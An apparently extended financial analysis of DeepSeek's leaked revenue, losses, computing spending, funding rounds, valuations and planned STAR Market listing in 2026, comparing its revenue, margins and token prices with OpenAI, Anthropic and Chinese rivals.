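Output tokens brought in about two thirds of the theoretical revenue. There were nearly 28 output tokens for every 100 input tokens, compared with about one per 100 in the sample agent workload. Only 56% of the input came from the cache. The 545% figure therefore describes a service that mostly answered questions, before agents made up much of the demand.

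The calculation applied R1's full price to every token. DeepSeek's actual revenue was lower because the website and app were free to use, V3 was much cheaper than R1, and customers got a discount at night.

The cost side was also narrow, covering the chips that served users but not the training of new models. The Decoder reports that DeepSeek used all its servers for users during busy daytime hours and moved some to research and training at night. The chips that users didn't need at night therefore probably did not count as a serving cost during those hours.

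Capital Brief's *China's DeepSeek reveals massive 'theoretical' margins* puts the theoretical revenue at just over $200 million a year. DeepSeek's leaked 2025 revenue was about $7 million, or 3% of that. At the same daily cost, a year of serving would have come to about $32 million, more than four times the leaked revenue. If use stayed at that level, DeepSeek lost money in 2025 on serving alone, before paying for any research.

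These figures are hard to reconcile with the Financial Times report that revenue covered DeepSeek's ongoing costs in February 2025. At $87,072 a day, serving alone would have cost about $2.4 million that month, roughly a third of the leaked full-year revenue. Both reports can be right only if February was an exceptional month or the Financial Times' sources counted costs differently.

The 545% figure was thus a reasonable estimate of what DeepSeek could earn on tokens sold at R1's price. It was a very poor guide to the company's profits, because DeepSeek apparently earned little or nothing on most of its tokens.

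### From gross profit to net loss

The table shows the 2026 figures from revenue down to the net loss, assuming that all revenue came from the API. The total for remaining costs is the amount needed to get from the gross profit to the leaked loss.

| Millions of yuan | January to July 2026 | Average month |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 475 | 68 |
| Direct cost of the API | −81 | −12 |
| Other direct costs | −182 | −26 |
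| Gross profit | 212 | 30 |
| Remaining costs, less other income | −927 | −132 |
| Net loss | −715 | −102 |

Other income reduces the total for remaining costs, so the costs themselves were probably higher than 927 million yuan.

DeepSeek's average monthly loss rose 31%, from about 78 million yuan in 2025 to 102 million in 2026. 张 described the loss as narrowing, from 935 million yuan to 715 million, but the 2026 figure covers only seven months. At that rate, DeepSeek would lose about 1.2 billion yuan over the full year.

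The loss shrank relative to sales. DeepSeek lost almost 20 yuan for every yuan of revenue in 2025 and about 1.5 yuan in the first seven months of 2026. Its costs, net of other income, roughly doubled from 82 million yuan a month to 170 million. Monthly costs rose by 88 million yuan and monthly revenue by 64 million, so the monthly loss increased even though revenue grew tenfold.

DeepSeek's monthly loss may have narrowed during those seven months, even though it was larger on average than in 2025. If sales reached 224 million yuan in July, as a run rate of $400 million implies, and the cost of the chatbot and all other remaining costs stayed at their monthly averages, DeepSeek would have lost more than 150 million yuan in January and made a profit of about 27 million in July. Costs probably rose as the company bought more computing, so a profit in July is far from certain, but the loss could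 still have been narrowing by the summer.

### How 11 billion yuan of spending fits beside a 715 million loss

DeepSeek spent about 11 billion yuan on AI computing from January to July, 23 times its revenue and 15 times its net loss. According to 智东西, this covers renting servers with AI chips and buying chips and other computing equipment. DeepSeek spent about 1.2 billion yuan in all of 2025. Average monthly spending therefore rose almost sixteenfold, from about 100 million yuan to about 1.6 billion, though 张 described the increase as nearly tenfold.

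The summary of 黄 (2026), *冲刺IPO的DeepSeek并不缺钱*, an analysis for the Chinese business site 虎嗅 (Huxiu), wrongly places the spending, revenue and loss in the first seven months of 2025. The article itself gives the correct year.

Spending can be much larger than the loss because the price of equipment becomes a cost gradually over its years of use, as with Lantern's servers. Similarly, rent that DeepSeek pays in advance becomes a cost only as each month arrives.

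The leaked figures limit how much of the 11 billion yuan DeepSeek could have recorded as costs by the end of July. Revenue and the net loss add up to 1.19 billion yuan, which equals total costs minus other income. Unless other income was large, DeepSeek had not yet recorded at least 9.8 billion yuan of the spending as costs. It would hold that amount as assets, such as chips, deposits on orders and prepaid rent.

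The next table shows how much DeepSeek would have had to charge by the end of July under different assumptions. One column treats all the spending as equipment that lasts five years. The other treats half as equipment and half as rent paid two years in advance.

| When the equipment and rented servers came into use | All bought (millions of yuan) | Half bought, half rented (millions of yuan) |
|---|---|---|
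| 1 January | 1,283 | 2,246 |
| Evenly from January to July | 642 | 1,123 |
| 1 July | 183 | 321 |
| After July | 0 | 0 |

If all the equipment had come into use on 1 January, the charge would have exceeded DeepSeek's total costs in both cases. Even steady deliveries would have left only 67 million yuan for salaries, electricity and older equipment if half the spending was prepaid rent. Most of the equipment therefore probably arrived late in the period, was bought rather than rented, or was not yet in use.

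Late spending would also fit the timing of DeepSeek's funding. The company received its first outside money in June, and its computing budget for all of 2025 was about a tenth of what it spent in these seven months. But nobody has reported the spending month by month.

The retellings also don't divide the 11 billion yuan between purchases and rent, or give the service life that DeepSeek assumes for its chips, its salaries, its cash balance or its other income. If DeepSeek still had 40 billion yuan from the June round and earned 2% a year on it, six weeks of interest would come to about 92 million yuan, nearly as much as the average monthly loss. It is unclear whether High-Flyer still pays for anything that DeepSeek uses, which would make the loss look smaller.

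Much of this spending will appear as a cost in later accounts. Spread over five years, 11 billion yuan adds about 183 million yuan a month to costs. If DeepSeek's other costs stayed at their monthly averages and the API margin did not change, the company would need a run rate of roughly $740 million to break even. At the $1 billion that Liang reported in September, it would make a profit of about 120 million yuan a month. At $650 million, which the same usage would have brought in at V4.1-Flash's lower prices, it would lose about 40 million yuan a month.

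These estimates leave out cost increases and margin improvements. If serving costs stayed the same while average prices rose to 2.3 times their old level, as they did for evenly spread V4 Flash use in August, the API margin would rise to about 93%. But costs could also rise, because DeepSeek was planning to hire and could afford far more equipment after its second funding round. No figure for its loss after July appears to have been published.

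### Training takes most of the computing

DeepSeek split its computing capacity between training, which took over 70%, and serving, which took under 30%. Together with the gross margin, this split gives a rough estimate of what training cost. If the 263 million yuan of direct costs covered 30% of the computing, the other 70% cost about 614 million yuan.

That would leave about 313 million of the 927 million yuan in remaining costs for everything else, after other income. DeepSeek has about 300 employees, according to 腾讯科技's *DeepSeek科创板IPO加速，中信或为辅导机构*, so the remainder is about 1 million yuan per employee over seven months. That is believable for a laboratory whose researchers are in high demand.

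The estimate is sensitive to the serving share, which 张 gives only as an upper limit. If serving took less than about 22% of the computing, training would have cost more than the entire 927 million yuan. The split also describes capacity in September rather than costs from January to July, and training may need more expensive chips.

If free users also account for most of the serving costs, paying customers used under a tenth of DeepSeek's computing (31% of less than 30%). DeepSeek earned its tenfold revenue growth with a small part of its chips and used most of the rest to build models it had not yet sold.

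This fits what Liang told investors in September, that expanding revenue was not the company's current priority. He may have been managing their expectations, since revenue was tiny compared with the valuation they were paying. But the computing split and the size of the research costs support his statement.

### The June funding round

High-Flyer covered DeepSeek's costs until the June round, which raised about 51 billion yuan. 金融界's *知情人士证实DeepSeek备战科创板IPO，中信已入场尽调，尚未签订正式的上市辅导协议* (2026) gives approximate figures for the contributions.

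| Investor | Billions of yuan |
|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | 20 |
| Tencent, the internet company | 10 |
| CATL, the battery maker, and related funds | 5 |
| NetEase, JD.com, Monolith and IDG Capital | 3 each |
| Loyal Valley Capital and Shixiang | 1.5 each |
| National AI industry investment fund | 0.98 |

Outside investors therefore supplied about 31 billion yuan, and Liang supplied the other 20 billion. His share alone could cover a loss of 102 million yuan a month for 16 years, but it would pay for little more than one year of computing at the average monthly rate from January to July. DeepSeek needs capital to buy computing, and the net loss barely reflected those purchases.

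The investors got little influence over how Liang balances research against revenue. Except for the national AI fund, which bought its shares directly, they put their money into a partnership that Liang controls and have no votes, according to 郑 (2026) in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*. They also accepted a five-year lock-up, during which they may not sell.

Others still tried to get in despite the restrictions. 黄 relays a Financial Times report that one Hong Kong family office received offers of DeepSeek shares through eight channels. Some investors had set up companies to sell parts of their allocation, and other intermediaries added further layers. Some charged 6% to more than 15% upfront, and some demanded up to 40% of any excess profit. Liang began to check some of the final investors himself.

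### The second round

DeepSeek began raising money again in mid-July, a month after the first round. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report of 22 October that the company had completed a $15 billion round. Reports at the end of October put the amount at 105.5 billion yuan, about $15.7 billion at the exchange rate used for the revenue figures.

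The round appeared in China's company register in November. The register lists 31 new investors in a partnership called Hangzhou Chengyan, which holds 17.265% of DeepSeek. Tencent and CATL's funds each supplied about 9.6% of the partnership's capital, followed by China Mobile and a subsidiary of the investment bank CITIC Securities with about 7.7% each. These investors have no votes either. Liang owns 99% of the company that manages the partnership.

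The register does not show how much money DeepSeek received, and the company had not disclosed the amount by 20 November, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. But the registered shares fit the leaked total closely. Tencent reportedly paid 10 billion yuan for 9.5653% of the partnership, which implies that the partnership raised about 104.5 billion yuan. 科创板日报's *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (2026) reports that Monolith's fund paid 7.5 billion yuan for 7.174%, which implies the same total.

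That leaves about 1 billion yuan of the reported 105.5 billion that did not come through the partnership. The register also explains this gap, because DeepSeek issued slightly more new capital than the partnership received. At the price the partnership paid, the difference is worth about 0.98 billion yuan, the same amount that the national AI fund invested directly in June. 腾讯科技 reported in September that the fund planned to invest again, so it is probably the other investor.

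Investors paid these sums after receiving few documents and learning little about the company. According to one of 科创板日报's sources, investors asked for better terms, but DeepSeek almost always refused to discuss them. At least one state-owned investor stayed out because its rules barred it from joining the partnership structure. The size of the round is good evidence of demand for DeepSeek's shares, but it does little to support the leaked revenue and loss figures, because many of the buyers may have had little chance to check them.

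The two rounds together raised about 156.5 billion yuan. If DeepSeek kept spending on computing at its average rate from January to July, the money would last more than eight years. If it spent five times as much, the money would last about twenty months.

### Conflicting valuations

A funding round's valuation is the price it implies for the whole company. The post-money valuation is the pre-money valuation plus the new investment. Reports differ on both of DeepSeek's rounds.

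| Round | Valuation | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| June | about 330 billion yuan, post-money | figure mentioned at the time |
| June | about 351 billion yuan, post-money | calculated from Korrun's stock-exchange filing |
| June | $52 billion to $59 billion | Reuters, relayed by Dina |
| June | about 400 billion yuan, post-money | one source in Jiang's article |
| Second round | about 500 billion yuan, pre-money | people involved in the deal |
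| Second round | about 615.5 billion yuan, post-money | media reports |
| Second round | about 605 billion yuan, post-money | calculated from the company register |

The lowest June figure comes from 第一财经's *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？31家出资方浮出水面* (2026). The filing's 351 billion yuan has the best support because it is based on a price that a fund paid. 科技新報's *DeepSeek 首輪外部集資估值逾 3,500 億人民幣* (2026) also reports that figure. Jiang attributes the 400 billion to one person. Reuters' dollar range converts to about 349 billion to 396 billion yuan, so it may reflect the same disagreement.

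Changes in DeepSeek's registered capital provide a check on the second round's valuation. IT之家 reports that the capital rose from 16,447,496 yuan to 19,918,707 yuan, so new shares made up 17.43% of the total. If investors paid 105.5 billion yuan for them, the whole company was worth about 105.5 ÷ 0.1743 = 605 billion yuan. Subtracting the new money gives about 500 billion yuan, the pre-money valuation DeepSeek had been seeking.

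The widely repeated figure of 615.5 billion yuan is about 10 billion higher. It may be an arithmetic error, or it may include shares not yet on the register, such as a reserve for employees. The difference is under 2% and matters little when judging whether the price is reasonable. At 605 billion yuan, investors paid about 90 times the $1 billion run rate, or more than 700 times annualized revenue for January to July.

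Liang's stake is also uncertain. IT之家 puts his direct and indirect holdings at 67.42% after the second round, while 动察Beating had reported more than 75%. At the June valuation of 351 billion yuan, outside investors would hold about 25% after both rounds, leaving about 75% for Liang and any other insiders. The two figures may differ in how they count shares held by DeepSeek's staff. Liang keeps control in either case.

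### The planned Shanghai listing

DeepSeek plans to list on the STAR Market, the Shanghai Stock Exchange's board for technology companies. According to 钛媒体's *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙*, it was talking to accountants and banks in July and aimed to finish its financial report by the end of December. It would then apply at the end of 2026 or in early 2027.

By 9 September CITIC Securities was examining DeepSeek's business and finances. 金融界 reported that the two companies had not yet signed a formal agreement for pre-listing guidance, which a Chinese company usually has to receive from an investment bank and register before applying to list. CITIC's subsidiary later invested in the second round, so the bank preparing the listing also gained a financial interest in DeepSeek's value.

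Accounts differ on why DeepSeek wants to list. 鞭牛士's *消息称DeepSeek已聘请中信证券进行上市辅导，冲刺IPO* (2026), which retells a Reuters report, says the company urgently needs capital to pay for computing, research and staff. 黄 argues that DeepSeek is not short of money and that a listing would mainly serve to let investors sell their shares and to replace private agreements with public rules. 黄's argument is stronger after the second round, which closed more than a month after both articles appeared.

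Keeping researchers is another reason. 鞭牛士 reports that Liang wants to offer core researchers more attractive share awards because ByteDance and Xiaomi have been hiring them away with high pay. Listed shares have a public price and employees can eventually sell them, so they are worth more to a researcher than a stake in a private company. Share awards also count as an expense, although the company pays no cash for them, so they could increase the net loss in later years.

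腾讯科技 reported that the lock-up for second-round investors might fall from five years to three, to suit the listing rules. In September DeepSeek appointed its first chief financial officer, 严文韬 (Yan Wentao), a former partner at the venture arm of the investment firm Hillhouse, according to 第一财经.

The Wall Street Journal, citing sources, reported in October that DeepSeek might list early in 2027. 第一财经 reported on 19 November that the company was said to be planning to submit its prospectus at the end of 2026 and list in 2027. A prospectus would contain audited accounts, including revenue for each year, the cost of serving free users and how computing spend was split between purchases and rent.

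## Comparing DeepSeek's revenue with its rivals'

DeepSeek has yet to submit a prospectus, but its American rival Anthropic filed one publicly on 26 October 2026 to list on Nasdaq, and added its third-quarter results a week later (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The quarterly accounts are unaudited, but they are more reliable than leaked figures.

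A fair comparison sets revenue against revenue over periods of equal length, and run rate against run rate at about the same date. The table converts all figures to monthly amounts. "Filed" means the figure is in a securities filing, "announced" that the company disclosed it another way, and "leaked" that unnamed people gave it to a news outlet. "Press report" marks figures whose origin is unclear from the accounts cited here.

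| Company | Measure (2026) | Amount | Per month | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Revenue, January to July | $70.7 million | $10 million | leaked |
| OpenAI | Revenue, January to March | $5.7 billion | $1.9 billion | leaked |
| Anthropic | Revenue, January to March | $4.7 billion | $1.6 billion | filed |
| Anthropic | Revenue, April to June | $11.6 billion | $3.9 billion | filed |
| Anthropic | Revenue, July to September | $17.0 billion | $5.7 billion | filed |
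| DeepSeek | Run rate, July | $400–500 million | $33–42 million | leaked |
| DeepSeek | Run rate, September | $1 billion | $83 million | leaked |
| OpenAI | Run rate, August | over $40 billion | $3.3 billion | press report |
| Anthropic | Run rate, end of July | $65 billion | $5.4 billion | press report |
| Anthropic | Run rate, 31 October | $81 billion | $6.8 billion | filed |
| Z.ai | Run rate, by September | $1.8 billion | $150 million | announced |
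| MiniMax | Run rate, February | $150 million | $13 million | announced |
| MiniMax | Run rate, August | $800 million | $67 million | announced |
| Moonshot | Run rate, by September | about $1 billion | $83 million | press report |

### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's monthly revenue in the first quarter was about 190 times DeepSeek's monthly average from January to July. Anthropic's monthly revenue in the second quarter was about 380 times that average.

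The OpenAI comparison understates the gap, because DeepSeek's average includes a strong summer and OpenAI's figure stops in March. Under the two hypothetical sales paths used earlier to reconcile the leaks, DeepSeek would have earned only $3 million to $5 million in the first quarter, less than a thousandth of OpenAI's revenue. In the second quarter it would have earned $32 million to $35 million, and Anthropic's revenue would have been 330 to 360 times as large.

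Anthropic's filing also provides a small test of the leaks. In August, The Information put Anthropic's second-quarter revenue at $11.5 billion, according to 智东西, and the filed figure was $11.555 billion. Press reports of third-quarter revenue, given as $16.8 billion in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026), were also within 1% of the filed amount. This is a modest reason to trust the DeepSeek figures in the same August article, though The Information presumably had different sources for each company.

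DeepSeek looks somewhat bigger when compared by run rate. Anthropic's run rate at the end of July was 130 to 160 times DeepSeek's, and OpenAI's in August was 80 to 100 times. By September DeepSeek's run rate had reached $1 billion, while Anthropic's third-quarter revenue multiplied by four was $68 billion. The ratio of Anthropic's revenue to DeepSeek's had therefore roughly halved, probably in large part because DeepSeek raised its prices in August. Anthropic's run rate reached about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), but there is no DeepSeek figure for that month.

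When a customer buys through a cloud platform, Anthropic records the full price as revenue, while OpenAI records only its own share (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*). OpenAI's revenue is therefore larger relative to Anthropic's than the table shows. The choice of method should make little difference to DeepSeek's figure, because DeepSeek sells mostly through its own API.

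### Growth from a very small base

DeepSeek's revenue grew tenfold from about $7 million, an increase of about $64 million. OpenAI earned about that much in one day in the first quarter.

Anthropic grew by a similar multiple from a far larger base. Its third-quarter revenue rose 1,127% in a year, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). That is an increase of $15.6 billion, to about 12 times the earlier level.

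The next table compares growth in run rates. DeepSeek's starting figure is an outside estimate by Sacra. OpenAI's is the $30 billion that You and Bye give for OpenAI and Anthropic combined at the start of 2026, minus Anthropic's $9 billion.

| Company | Earlier run rate | Later run rate | Multiple | Average gain per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | $12 million (end of 2025) | $1 billion (September) | 83 | $110 million |
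| Z.ai | $74 million (January) | $1.6 billion (August) | 22 | $218 million |
| Anthropic | $9 billion (end of 2025) | $81 billion (October) | 9 | $7.2 billion |
| MiniMax | $150 million (February) | $800 million (August) | 5 | $108 million |
| OpenAI | $21 billion (end of 2025) | $40 billion (August) | 1.9 | $2.4 billion |

DeepSeek has by far the highest growth multiple, but its revenue run rate rose each month by about as much as MiniMax's and half as much as Z.ai's.

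Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, makes the GLM models. Its growth without V4 Flash is further evidence that part of DeepSeek's rise came from growing demand across the market.

### The $11 billion estimate for six Chinese companies

In November 2026 several outlets reported that six leading Chinese companies earned about $11 billion a year from AI, roughly a tenth of the $105 billion earned by OpenAI and Anthropic. EconoTimes did not say who made the estimate. Yeni Akit's *Çinli yapay zekâ şirketlerinin geliri ABD’li iki rakibinin onda biri düzeyinde* (2026), an article from Turkey's Anadolu Agency, dates the figures to September.

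The source appears to be Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI companies. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* lists a report of 6 October by Cheryl Wu and Anson Ho, *How do Chinese AI companies make money?*, with the same six-company comparison and the same ratio of about 10%. The amounts for each company appear in a summary of that report by 张, in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*:

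- ByteDance, the owner of TikTok: $4 billion
- Alibaba: $2.4 billion
- Z.ai: $1.8 billion
- Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models: $1 billion
- DeepSeek: $1 billion
- MiniMax: $0.8 billion

These run rates add up to exactly $11 billion, but that is not a year's sales. They also come from different months, with ByteDance's apparently from July, Alibaba's from August and DeepSeek's from September. The American total combines $65 billion for Anthropic with $40 billion for OpenAI, the same amounts You and Bye published for Epoch AI in August. It was already out of date when the November articles appeared, because Anthropic's figure had risen to $81 billion, bringing the total to at least $121 billion.

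Accounts disagree about what the two largest Chinese figures, ByteDance's and Alibaba's, cover. EconoTimes wrote that they include cloud computing and related businesses. 张 wrote that they mainly reflect sales of access to models and leave out some AI income. 张's account is more credible because it summarises the report in detail. If it is right, the figures are reasonably comparable with DeepSeek's API revenue.

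Endeavour Tian and Logan Wright had reached nearly the same total in September in Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*. They estimated $10.7 billion for seven companies, the seventh being the video platform Kuaishou, according to 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). This is only partly a separate check, since both estimates rely on many of the same reported figures. The main difference is that Rhodium Group published a week before the $1 billion leak. It put DeepSeek at $500 million, half the figure Epoch AI used, according to China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026).

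That timing affects the valuation multiples in the Rhodium report, which put DeepSeek's valuation at 163 times its run rate, compared with 50 for Moonshot, 46 for Z.ai, 34 for OpenAI and 21 for Anthropic. The same $74 billion valuation is 74 times DeepSeek's September run rate, which is still the highest multiple of the five, but by a much smaller margin.

### Gross margins

DeepSeek's company-wide margin of 44.6% is the better figure to compare with OpenAI's and Anthropic's margins, which also cover whole companies. 张 wrote in August that DeepSeek's API margin of 82.9% was well ahead of theirs, but that figure covers only one part of DeepSeek.

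| Company | Whole company | Sales of model access only |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 44.6% (January to July 2026) | 82.9% (January to July 2026) |
| OpenAI | 39% (first quarter of 2026) | not given |
| Anthropic | 63% (forecast for 2026) | not given |
| Z.ai | about 26% (first half of 2026) | 24.6% (first half of 2026) |
| MiniMax | about 18% (first half of 2026) | 69.4% (January to September 2025) |

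DeepSeek was slightly ahead of OpenAI and well behind Anthropic. OpenAI's and Anthropic's margins come from leaks, while the company-wide figures for Z.ai and MiniMax are Rhodium's estimates. MiniMax's 69.4% also includes services for businesses.

Even the company-wide margins may cover different costs. OpenAI must pay Microsoft 20% of its revenue until 2030, according to The Decoder. If OpenAI counts that payment as a direct cost, its margin before the payment would be about 59%. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue in 2025 went to Microsoft, which also supplies much of OpenAI's computing.

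Free users also complicate the comparison. OpenAI spends $3.9 billion a year running ChatGPT for people who don't pay, according to a report in The Information cited by 张. That is about 30% of its 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion. If that spending is part of OpenAI's direct costs, its margin on paying customers alone would be far higher than 39%, just as DeepSeek's is far higher than 44.6%.

Anthropic's 63% gross margin is a forecast from before the filing, and the filing doesn't show whether it was right. Anthropic spent $9.863 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, or 58% of revenue. Sacra points out that this includes more than the cost of serving customers, so subtracting it from revenue would understate the gross margin.

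DeepSeek's margin is unusually high for an API business. Z.ai kept only about a quarter of its API revenue after direct costs, although it charges more for its main model than DeepSeek charges for Flash. MiniMax's margin was closer, at 69.4%, but that figure is from an earlier year. Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek's margin on the V4 series at 70% to 80%, slightly below the leaked figure.

### How much more text DeepSeek must process

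DeepSeek keeps a large share of each dollar its API earns, but it has to process far more text than its rivals to earn that dollar. The next table uses the prices Franzen listed on 10 September 2026. V4 Flash's earlier prices are converted from yuan. The last column shows what the sample workload would cost at each model's prices, excluding any extra charge for cache writes.

| Model | Output price per million tokens | Output tokens sold per dollar | Sample workload |
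|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | $25 | 40,000 | $97.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $20 | 50,000 | $78.00 |
| Kimi K3 | $15 | 67,000 | $58.50 |
| V4.1-Flash, peak | $1.20 | 830,000 | $3.27 |
| V4.1-Flash, off-peak | $0.60 | 1.7 million | $1.64 |
| V4 Flash, until 16 August | $0.30 | 3.4 million | $1.32 |

When DeepSeek earned the 475 million yuan, partly from V4 Flash, it had to sell 50 of that model's output tokens to match Moonshot's revenue from one Kimi K3 output token, and 84 to match Anthropic's from one Opus 5 output token. With V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek has to sell 42 output tokens off-peak, or 21 at peak, to match one from Opus 5.

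For agents, the current price difference is larger than the difference in output prices. Anthropic charges $0.50 per million cached input tokens for Opus 5, while DeepSeek charges $0.003 off-peak for V4.1-Flash, about 170 times less. The sample workload therefore costs about 60 times as much on Opus 5. A more expensive model may need fewer tokens for the same job, so the difference in cost per finished task can be smaller.

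Price could explain most of the revenue gap between Anthropic and DeepSeek. Anthropic's revenue run rate in the third quarter was about 68 times DeepSeek's in September. The sample workload cost about 40 times as much on Opus 5 as on V4 Flash at its off-peak price after the August rise, and 60 times as much as on V4.1-Flash. If all their revenue came from such work at those prices, Anthropic would have processed 1.1 to 1.7 times as much text as DeepSeek.

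The real difference in use is probably wider, because Anthropic also sells cheaper models and subscriptions, which bring in less per token, and part of DeepSeek's revenue came from the more expensive V4 Pro. If all of it had come from V4 Pro, Anthropic would have processed about five times as much text as DeepSeek. Even so, the calculation suggests that DeepSeek is much closer to Anthropic in use than in revenue.

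Other companies also sell at these prices. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and MiniMax-M3 both cost $1.20 per million output tokens in September, the same as V4.1-Flash at peak. Meta offered a version of Muse Spark for $0.20. Z.ai's main model, GLM-5.3, cost $4.40, but Fortune (2026) reported that Z.ai would charge $0.50 for the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash.

Z.ai soon found that a company has little control over the price of an open model. It released GLM-5.3-Flash on OpenRouter at half price on 26 August, along with the weights, and 26 other companies were selling it by 15 September, eight of them for less. 张 reports that Z.ai's share of the model's tokens on OpenRouter fell from 88% to 22% in 20 days. Z.ai's daily volume fell by 70%, even though total use of the model grew by 17%.

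Moonshot has tried to keep some of that money. Its licence for Kimi K3 requires companies that sell access to models and earn more than $20 million a year to sign a separate commercial agreement. According to a Reuters report that 张 cites, Moonshot was seeking up to 30% of the revenue from K3 services on the Microsoft, Amazon and Google clouds. It is unclear whether courts would enforce such terms, because the law has not settled who, if anyone, holds copyright in model weights.
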